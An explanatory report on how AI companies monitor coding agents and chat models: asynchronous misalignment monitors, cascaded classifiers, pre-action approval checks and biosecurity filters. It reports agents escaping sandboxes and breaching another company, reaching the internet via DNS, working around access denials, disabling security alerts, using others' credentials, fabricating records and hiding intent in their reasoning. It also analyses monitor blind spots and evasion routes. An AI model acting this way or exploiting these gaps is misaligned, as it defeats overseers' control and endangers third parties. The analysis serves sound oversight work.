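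The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. On FineHarm, the scores came from a small model trained for this task, and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful cases. On the other conversations, the scores came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, and every rule caught less than 80% of them. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no extra computation, the probability that the answering model assigned to its own words. In the maths test, with false alarms limited to about 30%, this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, while a separate checking model caught over 90%.

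### Checking what the cheap monitor passes

An operator who uses the whole budget on doubtful requests never learns how many harmful requests the probe confidently passes. Predicting the delegation value catches some of these, such as the question about the car, but this prediction can also be wrong, because it comes from a probe that reads the same hidden states. If an attacker exploits such a mistake, the cascade's records will show nothing unusual.

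The remedy is to keep part of the budget for a random sample of the requests that the probe passed. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and has a budget of 50,000 expert calls. It uses 45,000 on the most doubtful requests and 5,000 on a random selection from the other 955,000. The expert finds 90 harmful requests in the first group and 2 in the second. Each request in the random sample represents 191 requests, so the 2 cases imply that the probe passed about 382 harmful requests. The doubtful group would then contain only about a fifth of all the harmful requests, though an operator who saw only the first result might think the cascade was working well. An estimate from two cases is very uncertain, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400, but without the sample the operator would have no estimate.

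If the random sample contains no harmful requests for 30 days, the rule of three, applied to those 150,000 reviews, implies that the probe could still be passing up to about 19 a day, assuming the expert recognises every harmful request it reviews. Taking these reviews out of the escalation budget does little harm, because the 5,000 calls they replace each day would have gone to the least doubtful of the escalated requests.

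An operator can sample unevenly, reviewing a larger share of the requests that scored just below the escalation threshold than of the rest. Every request must still have some chance of selection, and the software must record that chance, as Dapper does with its traces. The operator can also review requests after the answers have been sent, as OpenAI does when monitoring its own agents.

The sample also helps train the probe that predicts delegation value, which learns from requests that both the first probe and the expert have classified. If the expert receives only doubtful requests, the training data will contain none of the first probe's confident mistakes, so the value probe can't learn to recognise them.

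## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: review after the fact

By March 2026, OpenAI was using a strong language model to monitor more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, which are models that work through programming tasks in many steps, running commands and editing files. The monitor returned its verdict within about 30 minutes of the end of a session. Because nobody had to wait for the verdict, the budget that mattered was response time (from the start of a harmful act to an effective intervention) rather than latency overhead.

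### Reading every finished session

Coding agents inside an AI company need close watching. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, explains that they can reach some company systems, read the code behind the safeguards and sometimes try to change it. The monitor, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full conversation, including the instructions, the agent's messages, every tool call and its result, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitor gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and staff saw only those cases.

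In five months the monitor checked tens of millions of conversations. About 1,000 of them, or fewer than 1 in 10,000, set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from employees provoking misbehaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming.

One flagged agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before accepting the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not eliminate them. The flag came too late to affect that session, but it led to a fix that helped later ones, much as a GWP-ASan report does.

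OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, but employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and the cases that are hardest for a monitor to catch may also be hard for employees to notice. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI cautioned that this test is easier than real work in several respects.

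The clean record at the highest severity is hard to interpret without a figure for recall. Suppose the monitor read 20 million sessions. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one such case in 6 million sessions if recall is 0.9, but one in about 670,000 if recall is 0.1. If the monitor can't recognise scheming at all, the record sets no upper limit.

### What a late verdict can still prevent

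The response time of an asynchronous monitor has four parts:

R = w + v + h + a,

where w is the wait until the next check, v the time the monitor takes to reach a verdict and send an alert, h the time until a person starts to look, and a the time that person needs to stop the agent. If D is the time from the start of the act to damage that nobody can undo, the monitor prevents the damage only when R is less than D.

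In the March design, w depended on the length of the session. If an agent did something harmful 10 minutes into a three-hour session, the review would start 170 minutes later and could take another 30, so staff might not learn of it for 200 minutes. If the same act came 10 minutes into a 15-minute session, they would know within 35 minutes.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and restored limited use after making changes that included monitoring the agent's whole course of action.

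D varies far more than R. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and only a check before the action takes effect would prevent that. Breaking into another company's systems may take days, so a monitor that is half an hour behind could still catch it in time.

### The July breach began where no monitor was running

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model when agents running on it got out of their sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. They went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for these evaluations. (Misalignment here means conduct that departs from what the company intends, such as deception or unauthorised action.)

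The 99.9% figure from March was a share of internal coding traffic. These monitors did not cover the evaluations where the breach began, so making them faster or more accurate would have made no difference.

The agents' first escape came more than 30 hours before the breach. Even a review half an hour after each session ended might have been early enough, if OpenAI had run one there and the sessions had ended in time.

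By October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every evaluation, every reinforcement learning run and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced. The monitoring also covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most work by models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and that the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

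### Four layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) divides the expanded system into layers numbered 0 to 3. The system is a cascade like Anthropic's, but it has more stages and includes software that investigates cases as well as scoring them.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them for high recall, as is usual for the first stage of a cascade, and uses the later layers to filter out false alarms.

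In layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools. It has the same context the agent had when it acted. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the model looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what the reviewer flags. It can read the whole history of a long task, including parts that the working agent has since condensed into a summary, and it can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It can also look up the purpose of an evaluation. In a hacking test, this helps it tell whether the working agent broke into the server it was assigned or a different one, which may be an emergency.

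OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator at this point. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Only the security investigators need to respond quickly.

Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, other system records and reports of earlier incidents. For example, a network log would show that a harmless-looking command opened an internet connection, which the transcript might not show. OpenAI uses this layer for sensitive work, including internal Codex traffic, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For work that skips layer 3, the investigator in layer 2 can send the alert directly.

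Each layer removes false alarms but slows the response. Suppose the reviewer examines 100,000 stretches of traffic a day and flags 1%, and the investigator confirms one flag in 50. Staff then get 20 alerts instead of 1,000. If an investigation takes five minutes, every real alert arrives five minutes later. That delay is worth accepting when the damage takes hours, but not when it takes seconds.

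### The random 5%

OpenAI also sends the layer 1 reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still working out whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. Probes are trained on examples, and a new kind of misconduct may not resemble any of them.

As protection, the sample adds little. Suppose that the probes flag 10% of traffic and that the reviewer recognises 90% of the misconduct it reads. The probes flag 95% of familiar misconduct but only 10% of an unfamiliar kind:

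| | Without the sample | With the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic the reviewer reads | 10% | 14.5% |
| Familiar misconduct caught | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Unfamiliar misconduct caught | 9.0% | 13.1% |

The reviewer does 45% more work, and most of the unfamiliar misconduct still goes undetected. The sample is more useful as a test of the probes, like the random sample of passed requests suggested for the Gemini cascade. Of 100 unfamiliar cases in a month, the reviewer would find about four in the sample, enough for OpenAI to learn that the probes are missing such cases.

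The detection formula from the GWP-ASan case implies that long-running misconduct is easier to catch this way if OpenAI samples each stretch of traffic independently rather than sampling whole tasks.

Internal Codex traffic and the frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train the most capable models, go straight to the reviewer, with no probes or random sampling. NDTV Profit attributes this exception to the sensitivity of the probes, which probably means that probes tuned for high recall would flag too much of this traffic to save many reviewer calls. If they flagged 80%, for example, they would cut the reviewer's calls by only a fifth, or less with the random sample included, and would still miss some misconduct.

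Evaluations, the kind of work in which the July breach began, are not on the list of exceptions. They therefore appear to go through the probes first, and a stretch of traffic that the probes clear has a 1 in 20 chance of further review.

### Why the monitors leave training alone

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is adjusted towards whatever earned a high reward. This gives OpenAI a reason for asynchronous monitoring that is unrelated to speed. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when the company penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent.

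When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. Blocking the act or lowering the reward would favour versions of the model that misbehave without triggering the monitor. Alerts would then become rarer, which would look like success even though the monitor was catching a smaller share of the misbehaviour. Asynchronous monitoring also means that training doesn't have to stop for every investigation.

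When review happens after the fact, the model may still earn a reward for misconduct and so learn to repeat it. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks how often the monitors flag a model during training, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. It also notes that safeguards that block an action limit what researchers can learn about how the model would have behaved without them.

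The chain of thought may become less informative over time even if OpenAI leaves the reward alone. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. A reviewer that depends on this reasoning may miss more as models improve. The network logs in layer 3 don't have this weakness, but an investigator consults them only after an earlier layer has flagged something.

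### How quickly an alert arrives

For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, the layer 1 reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes responding to an instruction, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart, a harmful act at a random moment would go unchecked for 15 minutes on average and 30 at most.

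High-priority cases typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, if paging is on for that kind of work. With the planned interval, staff would usually know of a detected act within about 45 minutes, plus the reviewer's reading time. They would then have to examine the systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, without waiting for a person, while the investigation continues.

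The response to a real incident in September 2026 was faster than that. A model in training found a way to reach the internet through DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, although its environment should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In the formula, w + v was at most 15 minutes and h was 3 minutes. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

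OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with its October monitors running. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the actual incident, so less than 2% of the time between leaving the sandbox and the breach would have passed.

The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of it has appeared. OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after the incident and knew in detail what the agents had done, which makes the replay an easier test than an unfamiliar attack. A replay also can't show how quickly staff would have understood the alert, or whether the agents would have acted differently if they had met resistance. The September case is better evidence of speed because it happened during live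 work. But it is a single incident, and because the monitors caught it, its response time isn't evidence about incidents they missed.

### Who can be woken at night

The 15-minute figure depends on somebody being available. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other monitored work can page them only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms.

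The March figures, tens of millions of sessions in five months, could mean about 200,000 sessions a day. If the whole system sent a false page for one session in 50,000, staff would get four false pages a day, and three of every four would arrive outside a 40-hour working week. With one real incident a month, staff would answer 120 false pages for every real one, and people who get that many soon stop treating each as an emergency. To keep false pages to one a month, the system could send them for no more than one session in 6 million.

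Limiting pages to working hours makes the response time depend on when the alert comes. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday might wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is 63 hours. The July agents needed roughly half that time to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face. They were taking part in an evaluation, and under the October rules, alerts from evaluations can page staff only in working hours. The 30-hour margin in the replay would therefore have helped only if the alert had come when staff could be paged in time, or if it had been one that pauses the work automatically.

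Frontier training is a reasonable choice for the one exception. In its November account, OpenAI says it is less certain of a model's alignment during training, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage.

OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit how long the activity could continue while waiting for a person to review the alert, at any hour. A false alarm at night would then halt work for some hours instead of waking someone, and the company would have to decide how much interrupted work it could accept.

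### Stated and effective coverage

The share of traffic that a monitor actually reads (effective coverage) can be lower than the share its operator says it reads (stated coverage). METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that tested OpenAI's system, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic meant for review may have gone unread from May to July 2026, according to Diario TI. The groups describe their work as a pilot, and they tested the version in use before the expansion. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they reported.

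In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its coding traffic went unread. The two figures cover different months, so the first may have been right at the time, but an operator that relied on it in June would have been badly misled. A monitor with a recall of 0.9 misses about 10% of harmful sessions at 99.9% coverage and 19% at 90% coverage.

A gap in coverage can also do more harm than its size suggests. If an operator checks a random 90% of sessions, the other 10% should contain about 10% of the misconduct. If the monitor instead misses that 10% because of how those sessions run, they may contain much more or much less, and the operator can't tell which from the traffic the monitor reads. OpenAI's random 5% sample doesn't help either, because it comes from traffic that has already passed through the probes.

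To find such a gap, an operator needs a count that doesn't depend on the monitor. It can compare the number of sessions logged by the servers that run the model with the number the monitor scored. It can also plant harmless imitations of misconduct in ordinary sessions and count how many produce an alert. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. If engineers feed these straight to the monitor, the tests measure its recall but not its coverage.

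The alert must also reach someone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A monitor can check all of such a session without prompting anyone to intervene, so a planted test case should count as caught only when a person receives the alert.

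The October account still gave no detection rates. OpenAI reported only that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna, and that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe. To find such failures sooner, it gives other agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These searches have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses the searches to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain such behaviour.

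## Coding agents that need approval: checks before an action takes effect

Some of a coding agent's actions do lasting damage before anyone can review them, so developers add a check that blocks each one until it is approved. For a long time, a person did this check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a language model, instead of the user, approves or refuses actions. It is meant to stop actions like three in the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database (one that live services depend on). Each agent was trying to finish its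 task but went further than the user intended.

### Which actions skip the check

Fixed rules settle most actions before they reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's lists of allowed and forbidden commands. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for some protected files. The user can undo those edits with version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

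Many users have told Claude Code to allow any command that starts with "python", which permits almost anything. Auto mode suspends such rules. An agent could also write a harmful script in an unchecked edit, but it would need a command to run the script, and the classifier is instructed to judge what the script would do.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of web pages and files, where an attacker could plant instructions. Anthropic found that including this material made the classifier miss more overreaching actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

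### Two stages and their errors

The classifier is a two-stage cascade. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model rereads the text and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the first.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Simulated data theft missed (1,000 cases) |
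|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

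Later tests give a wide range of results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands planted in a study. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of a stress test in which auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority. The test's prompts varied in how risky the task was and how much an action could affect. Auto mode missed 70% of the actions of the kind that should reach the classifier, so some of the failures lay in the rules that let actions skip the classifier. A Claude model graded the results, with human verification. The test doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work, but it suggests that the rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

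### What happens after a refusal

When Claude Code's auto mode refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about further actions.

The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance to pass. If every attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts passed. Real attempts are less independent, since the classifier receives much the same evidence each time.

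During an unattended run, nobody is available to approve an action. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

Claude Code also refuses an action when Anthropic's server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. Refusing usually does little harm in coding, but a moving vehicle can't always stop safely while it waits.

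### OpenAI's Auto-Review

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without approval. It must ask before doing anything outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Review, a separate agent that answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI says it requires Auto-Review for all internal Codex use (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). It has since specifically instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring.

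In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

On artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions in three kinds of attack, and 90.2% across all kinds, including deletion and tampering with data. However, Trębacz and colleagues judged that most of the additional actions it missed were not serious enough to block.

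The reviewer has access to more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it normally reads the agent's visible messages and command results, and can make its own read-only checks. This lets it trace where a file name or web address came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. In some cases, OpenAI's testers could mislead it into approving commands.

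In an outside test for Anthropic, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-Review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because attacks on Claude models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-Review.

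Auto-Review does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox. Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many individually acceptable steps. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents follows the whole sequence and can pause the session in such cases.

### A budget for each action

For a chat service, the budget rule compares the cost of a check with the time taken to answer one request. An agent's task consists of many actions in sequence, and the same user waits for all of them. A one-second check may take ten times as long as the command it examines and still be a small part of the task. If the task takes time T, the operator checks n actions, each check takes m and the budget is a share b, then

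n × m ≤ b × T.

Suppose a task takes 20 minutes and includes 200 actions, 30 of which change something. The last row of the table uses 7.2%, the share of actions that left the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot.

| Actions checked | Delay at 1 second each | Share of the task | Longest check within a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 200 s | about 17% | 0.3 s |
| The 30 that change something | 30 s | 2.5% | 2 s |
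| About 14 that leave the sandbox | 14 s | 1.2% | about 4 s |

Checking a random 15% of all actions would also add 30 seconds, but it would leave 85% of the changing actions unchecked. The rule that selects changing actions covers far more of them for the same delay, because the software can tell from an action's type whether it only reads data. A chat service has no similarly quick and reliable way to identify harmless requests.

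Neither company gives a typical time for one check. According to Anthropic's documentation, each check adds a round trip to a server before the action runs. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that there "may" be a small effect on cost and latency. Anthropic has stopped charging for the classifier on its individual and Team plans.

A second stage can save more time than it takes, as in this example using published error rates and assumed times. Suppose the first stage takes 0.5 seconds, the second takes 5 seconds, and an agent loses 20 seconds whenever the classifier wrongly blocks it. If the 8.5% rate applies to the 30 checked actions, the first stage flags about 2.5 harmless ones per task. Blocking them all would add 51 seconds of retries. Sending them to the second stage adds about 13 seconds, plus 2.4 seconds of retries for the 0.12 false blocks that remain per task. Counting both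 stages, the average check takes 0.93 seconds, close to the one second in the table.

Misses also add up over a task. If an agent attempts five damaging actions and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, it will almost certainly catch at least one, which is enough if the monitor only has to alert someone. But the chance of blocking all five is only 39%.

### When a later verdict is enough

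Some actions need no check in advance because their effects can be undone. Anthropic uses a scale of harm from 0 to 10 on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 and leaking a company's whole source code scores 10. Whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances. A command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless if there is no unsaved work, so Claude Code checks for unsaved work first and gives the result to the classifier. Sending code to a public store is a leak, even though sending the same code to a private one may be routine.

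If an action's effect can't be undone, checking the action afterward is enough only if the response comes before the harm is complete.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Time until lasting harm | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Yes | None | Afterwards |
| Delete unsaved work | No | Under a second | Before |
| Send a password to an outside server | No | Seconds | Before |
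| Start a costly computing job | Not the money spent | Hours | Soon afterwards |
| Break into another company's systems | No | Hours or days | Before if possible, and throughout |

The last two rows depend on being able to stop the agent. In the September incident at OpenAI, a person was reviewing the training run within about 18 minutes, but most of the response time came after the alert. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI has since built a control that halts model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop order.

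Researchers at Redwood Research use the term "live failures" for harm that is rapid and hard to recover from, though they question how much of the risk comes from such failures.

An operator can also change the setup so that an asynchronous check is enough for more actions. Automatic backups make many deletions reversible, and a ten-minute delay before outgoing messages leave the company would give an asynchronous monitor time to read them.

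### Users who switch the checks off

Safety checks that interrupt too often can make users less safe, because users stop reading them or turn them off. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all of them. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically allow some shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

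A high approval rate might only mean that most actions are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, people caught six. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data may do better.

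Automatic checks interrupt much less often. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a refusal. In sessions with 30 checked actions, false alarms alone would produce roughly that share, since a 0.4% false-alarm rate per action gives an 11% chance of at least one. The 10% figure therefore can't show that the refusals were justified, although Gusto's staff describe them as well judged. Neither figure measures how many users later switch the classifier off.

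Users do consider a question carefully when it is worth their time. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval and 3% of the prompts for single actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. One Gusto engineer does this by leaving auto mode and verifying each action by hand. He works in sessions of about 20 minutes, which should help because the testers' attention faded quickly.

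## Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse: the case for checking every exchange

The checks on coding agents mostly prevent accidents that users also want to avoid. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack wants the harmful answer. If a monitor blocks the request, that person can rephrase it, split it into parts or open another account. Few people do this, but one of them could cause enormous damage. Anthropic's classifiers check every exchange for this reason, and OpenAI adopted the same policy for an agent it released in July 2025.

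### ChatGPT agent's two monitors

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution applied the safeguards it would use if it had such evidence. These include a two-stage monitor that covers 100% of the agent's traffic and scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

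A fast classifier first checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns the answer to a category, which determines whether the user may see it. One category is help with making weapons, which has almost no legitimate use. Another is practical help with altering or growing a self-replicating agent such as a virus, which OpenAI calls high-risk dual use because vaccine researchers need such help too. A third is general scientific explanation, which the AI agent may provide.

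OpenAI reports recall for each stage, along with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Text about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two rows come from different tests. OpenAI tested the classifier on text resembling ordinary traffic, and the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, with borderline questions and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor's recall on cruder attempts is therefore probably higher. If both figures held for the same dangerous requests, the two stages together would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80% of them.

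Only the classifier reads all the traffic. If 2% of exchanges were about biology, it would pass about 2.6% of the total to the reasoning monitor, including false alarms. If the classifier took 20 milliseconds and the reasoning monitor two seconds, the average wait would grow by about 72 milliseconds, within the 5% budget of a service that answers in two seconds. But anyone asking about biology would wait twice as long as usual.

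The agent is also trained to refuse dangerous requests. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, it responded safely 87.9% of the time without help from the monitors. If the monitors caught 80% of the rest, about 2.4% of these prompts would get a dangerous answer. The true figure could be anywhere up to 12.1%, because a disguised request that gets past the agent may also get past the monitors.

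A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, has a similar monitor for both biology and hacking, according to a blog post by the security vendor NeuralTrust. Two versions of the model also have activation probes that run as they write. When the probes detect a suspicious pattern, the software pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. Only users whose answers look suspicious wait for this check.

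### What repeated attempts achieve

An operator can't take back an answer once a user has read it, so checking a small random sample gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one. Most attackers would need more, though. OpenAI expects someone developing a biological weapon to probe the model persistently for weeks or months. Its threat model identifies critical steps where failure would slow an attacker significantly or end the attempt.

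Checking every request makes it much harder for an attacker to collect answers for all these steps. Suppose the attacker needs 20 answers, the monitor detects 80% of dangerous requests, and the operator closes an account at the third blocked request.

| | Every request checked | Random 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts for each answer | 5 | 1.04 |
| Average answers before the account closes | 0.75 | 72 |
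| Chance of getting all 20 from one account | almost zero | 94% |

The attacker would need about 27 accounts on average if the monitor checked every request, but one would usually be enough if it checked a 5% sample. This difference is larger than the twentyfold difference in checking because a blocked request both denies the attacker an answer and counts towards closing the account.

These figures assume that the monitor misses requests at random. If a universal jailbreak gets past the monitor, checking every request gives no protection against it until someone repairs the monitor. OpenAI has a team that makes such repairs and looks for new jailbreaks in live traffic and on social media. OpenAI also pays selected researchers to report them.

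Review after delivery can still prevent harm if the attacker still has a lot of work to do. OpenAI relies on this as a second line of defence, and claims that it would detect any help that slipped through and respond before the misuse led to severe harm. The claim is plausible for a project that takes months, since a review the next day would leave time to close the account or call the police. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker could run a working attack program within minutes.

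Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also called for real-time oversight after the 2026 incidents in which AI models under evaluation acted without permission on the open internet. He warned that detection after the fact would not be enough by itself. He was discussing the models' own actions, not misuse by customers, but there is just as little time to respond when a person directs the attack.

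### A weak check on everything or a strong check on some

Checking every request may force an operator to use a weaker monitor. That monitor would probably still catch more harm than a strong one that checks only a random sample, since even a very weak monitor on all the traffic catches more than a strong one on a 5% sample. The strong monitor could catch more if the operator doesn't choose the sample at random.

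The objection is much stronger if the operator knows which traffic is most likely to be dangerous. Suppose that 80% of dangerous requests come from a tenth of the traffic, such as requests from accounts that often ask about pathogens. A strong monitor that checks only that tenth, with a recall of 0.9, would catch 72% of all dangerous requests, while a weak monitor that checks everything, with a recall of 0.5, would catch 50%.

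Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this kind of targeting to companies that use AI agents. They argue that a company should watch an agent that checks loan applications more closely than one that summarises meetings, and that many companies now choose what to monitor based on what their engineering budgets allow. The advice suits accidents, which don't shift to other tasks in response to monitoring, but an attacker may well move dangerous requests to where monitoring is weaker. If half of the dangerous requests in the closely watched tenth moved elsewhere, the strong monitor would catch only 36%, fewer than the weak one.

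The choice therefore depends on whether the person causing the harm can choose where it takes place. An attacker who knows that the strong monitor checks only biology questions will try to disguise a biology question as something else. ChatGPT agent's design has this weakness because the reasoning monitor never checks text that the classifier labels as another subject. Randomly sampling that text, as OpenAI does with traffic its internal probes let through, would eventually reveal the weakness but would do little to stop the attacker.

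### The burden on legitimate researchers

OpenAI set its monitors to favour recall over precision and acknowledges that they will sometimes block safe uses. The 64.7% precision comes from a test set with many dangerous examples. In live traffic, where dangerous requests are rare, a far larger share of the flags would be wrong.

For example, suppose that 100 out of 10 million biology exchanges are dangerous, and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. At its tested recall, it would block about 84 dangerous exchanges and 100,000 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 1,200 would be correct. Checking a random 5% of exchanges instead would reduce both the burden on researchers and the protection by 95%, with about 5,000 harmless exchanges and 4 dangerous ones blocked.

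Automatic bans would make the burden worse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a virologist who asked 300 questions would have three blocked on average, enough to lose the account under the three-block rule. OpenAI uses both automated systems and specialists in biological threats to review suspicious accounts, and the specialists should prevent many such mistakes.

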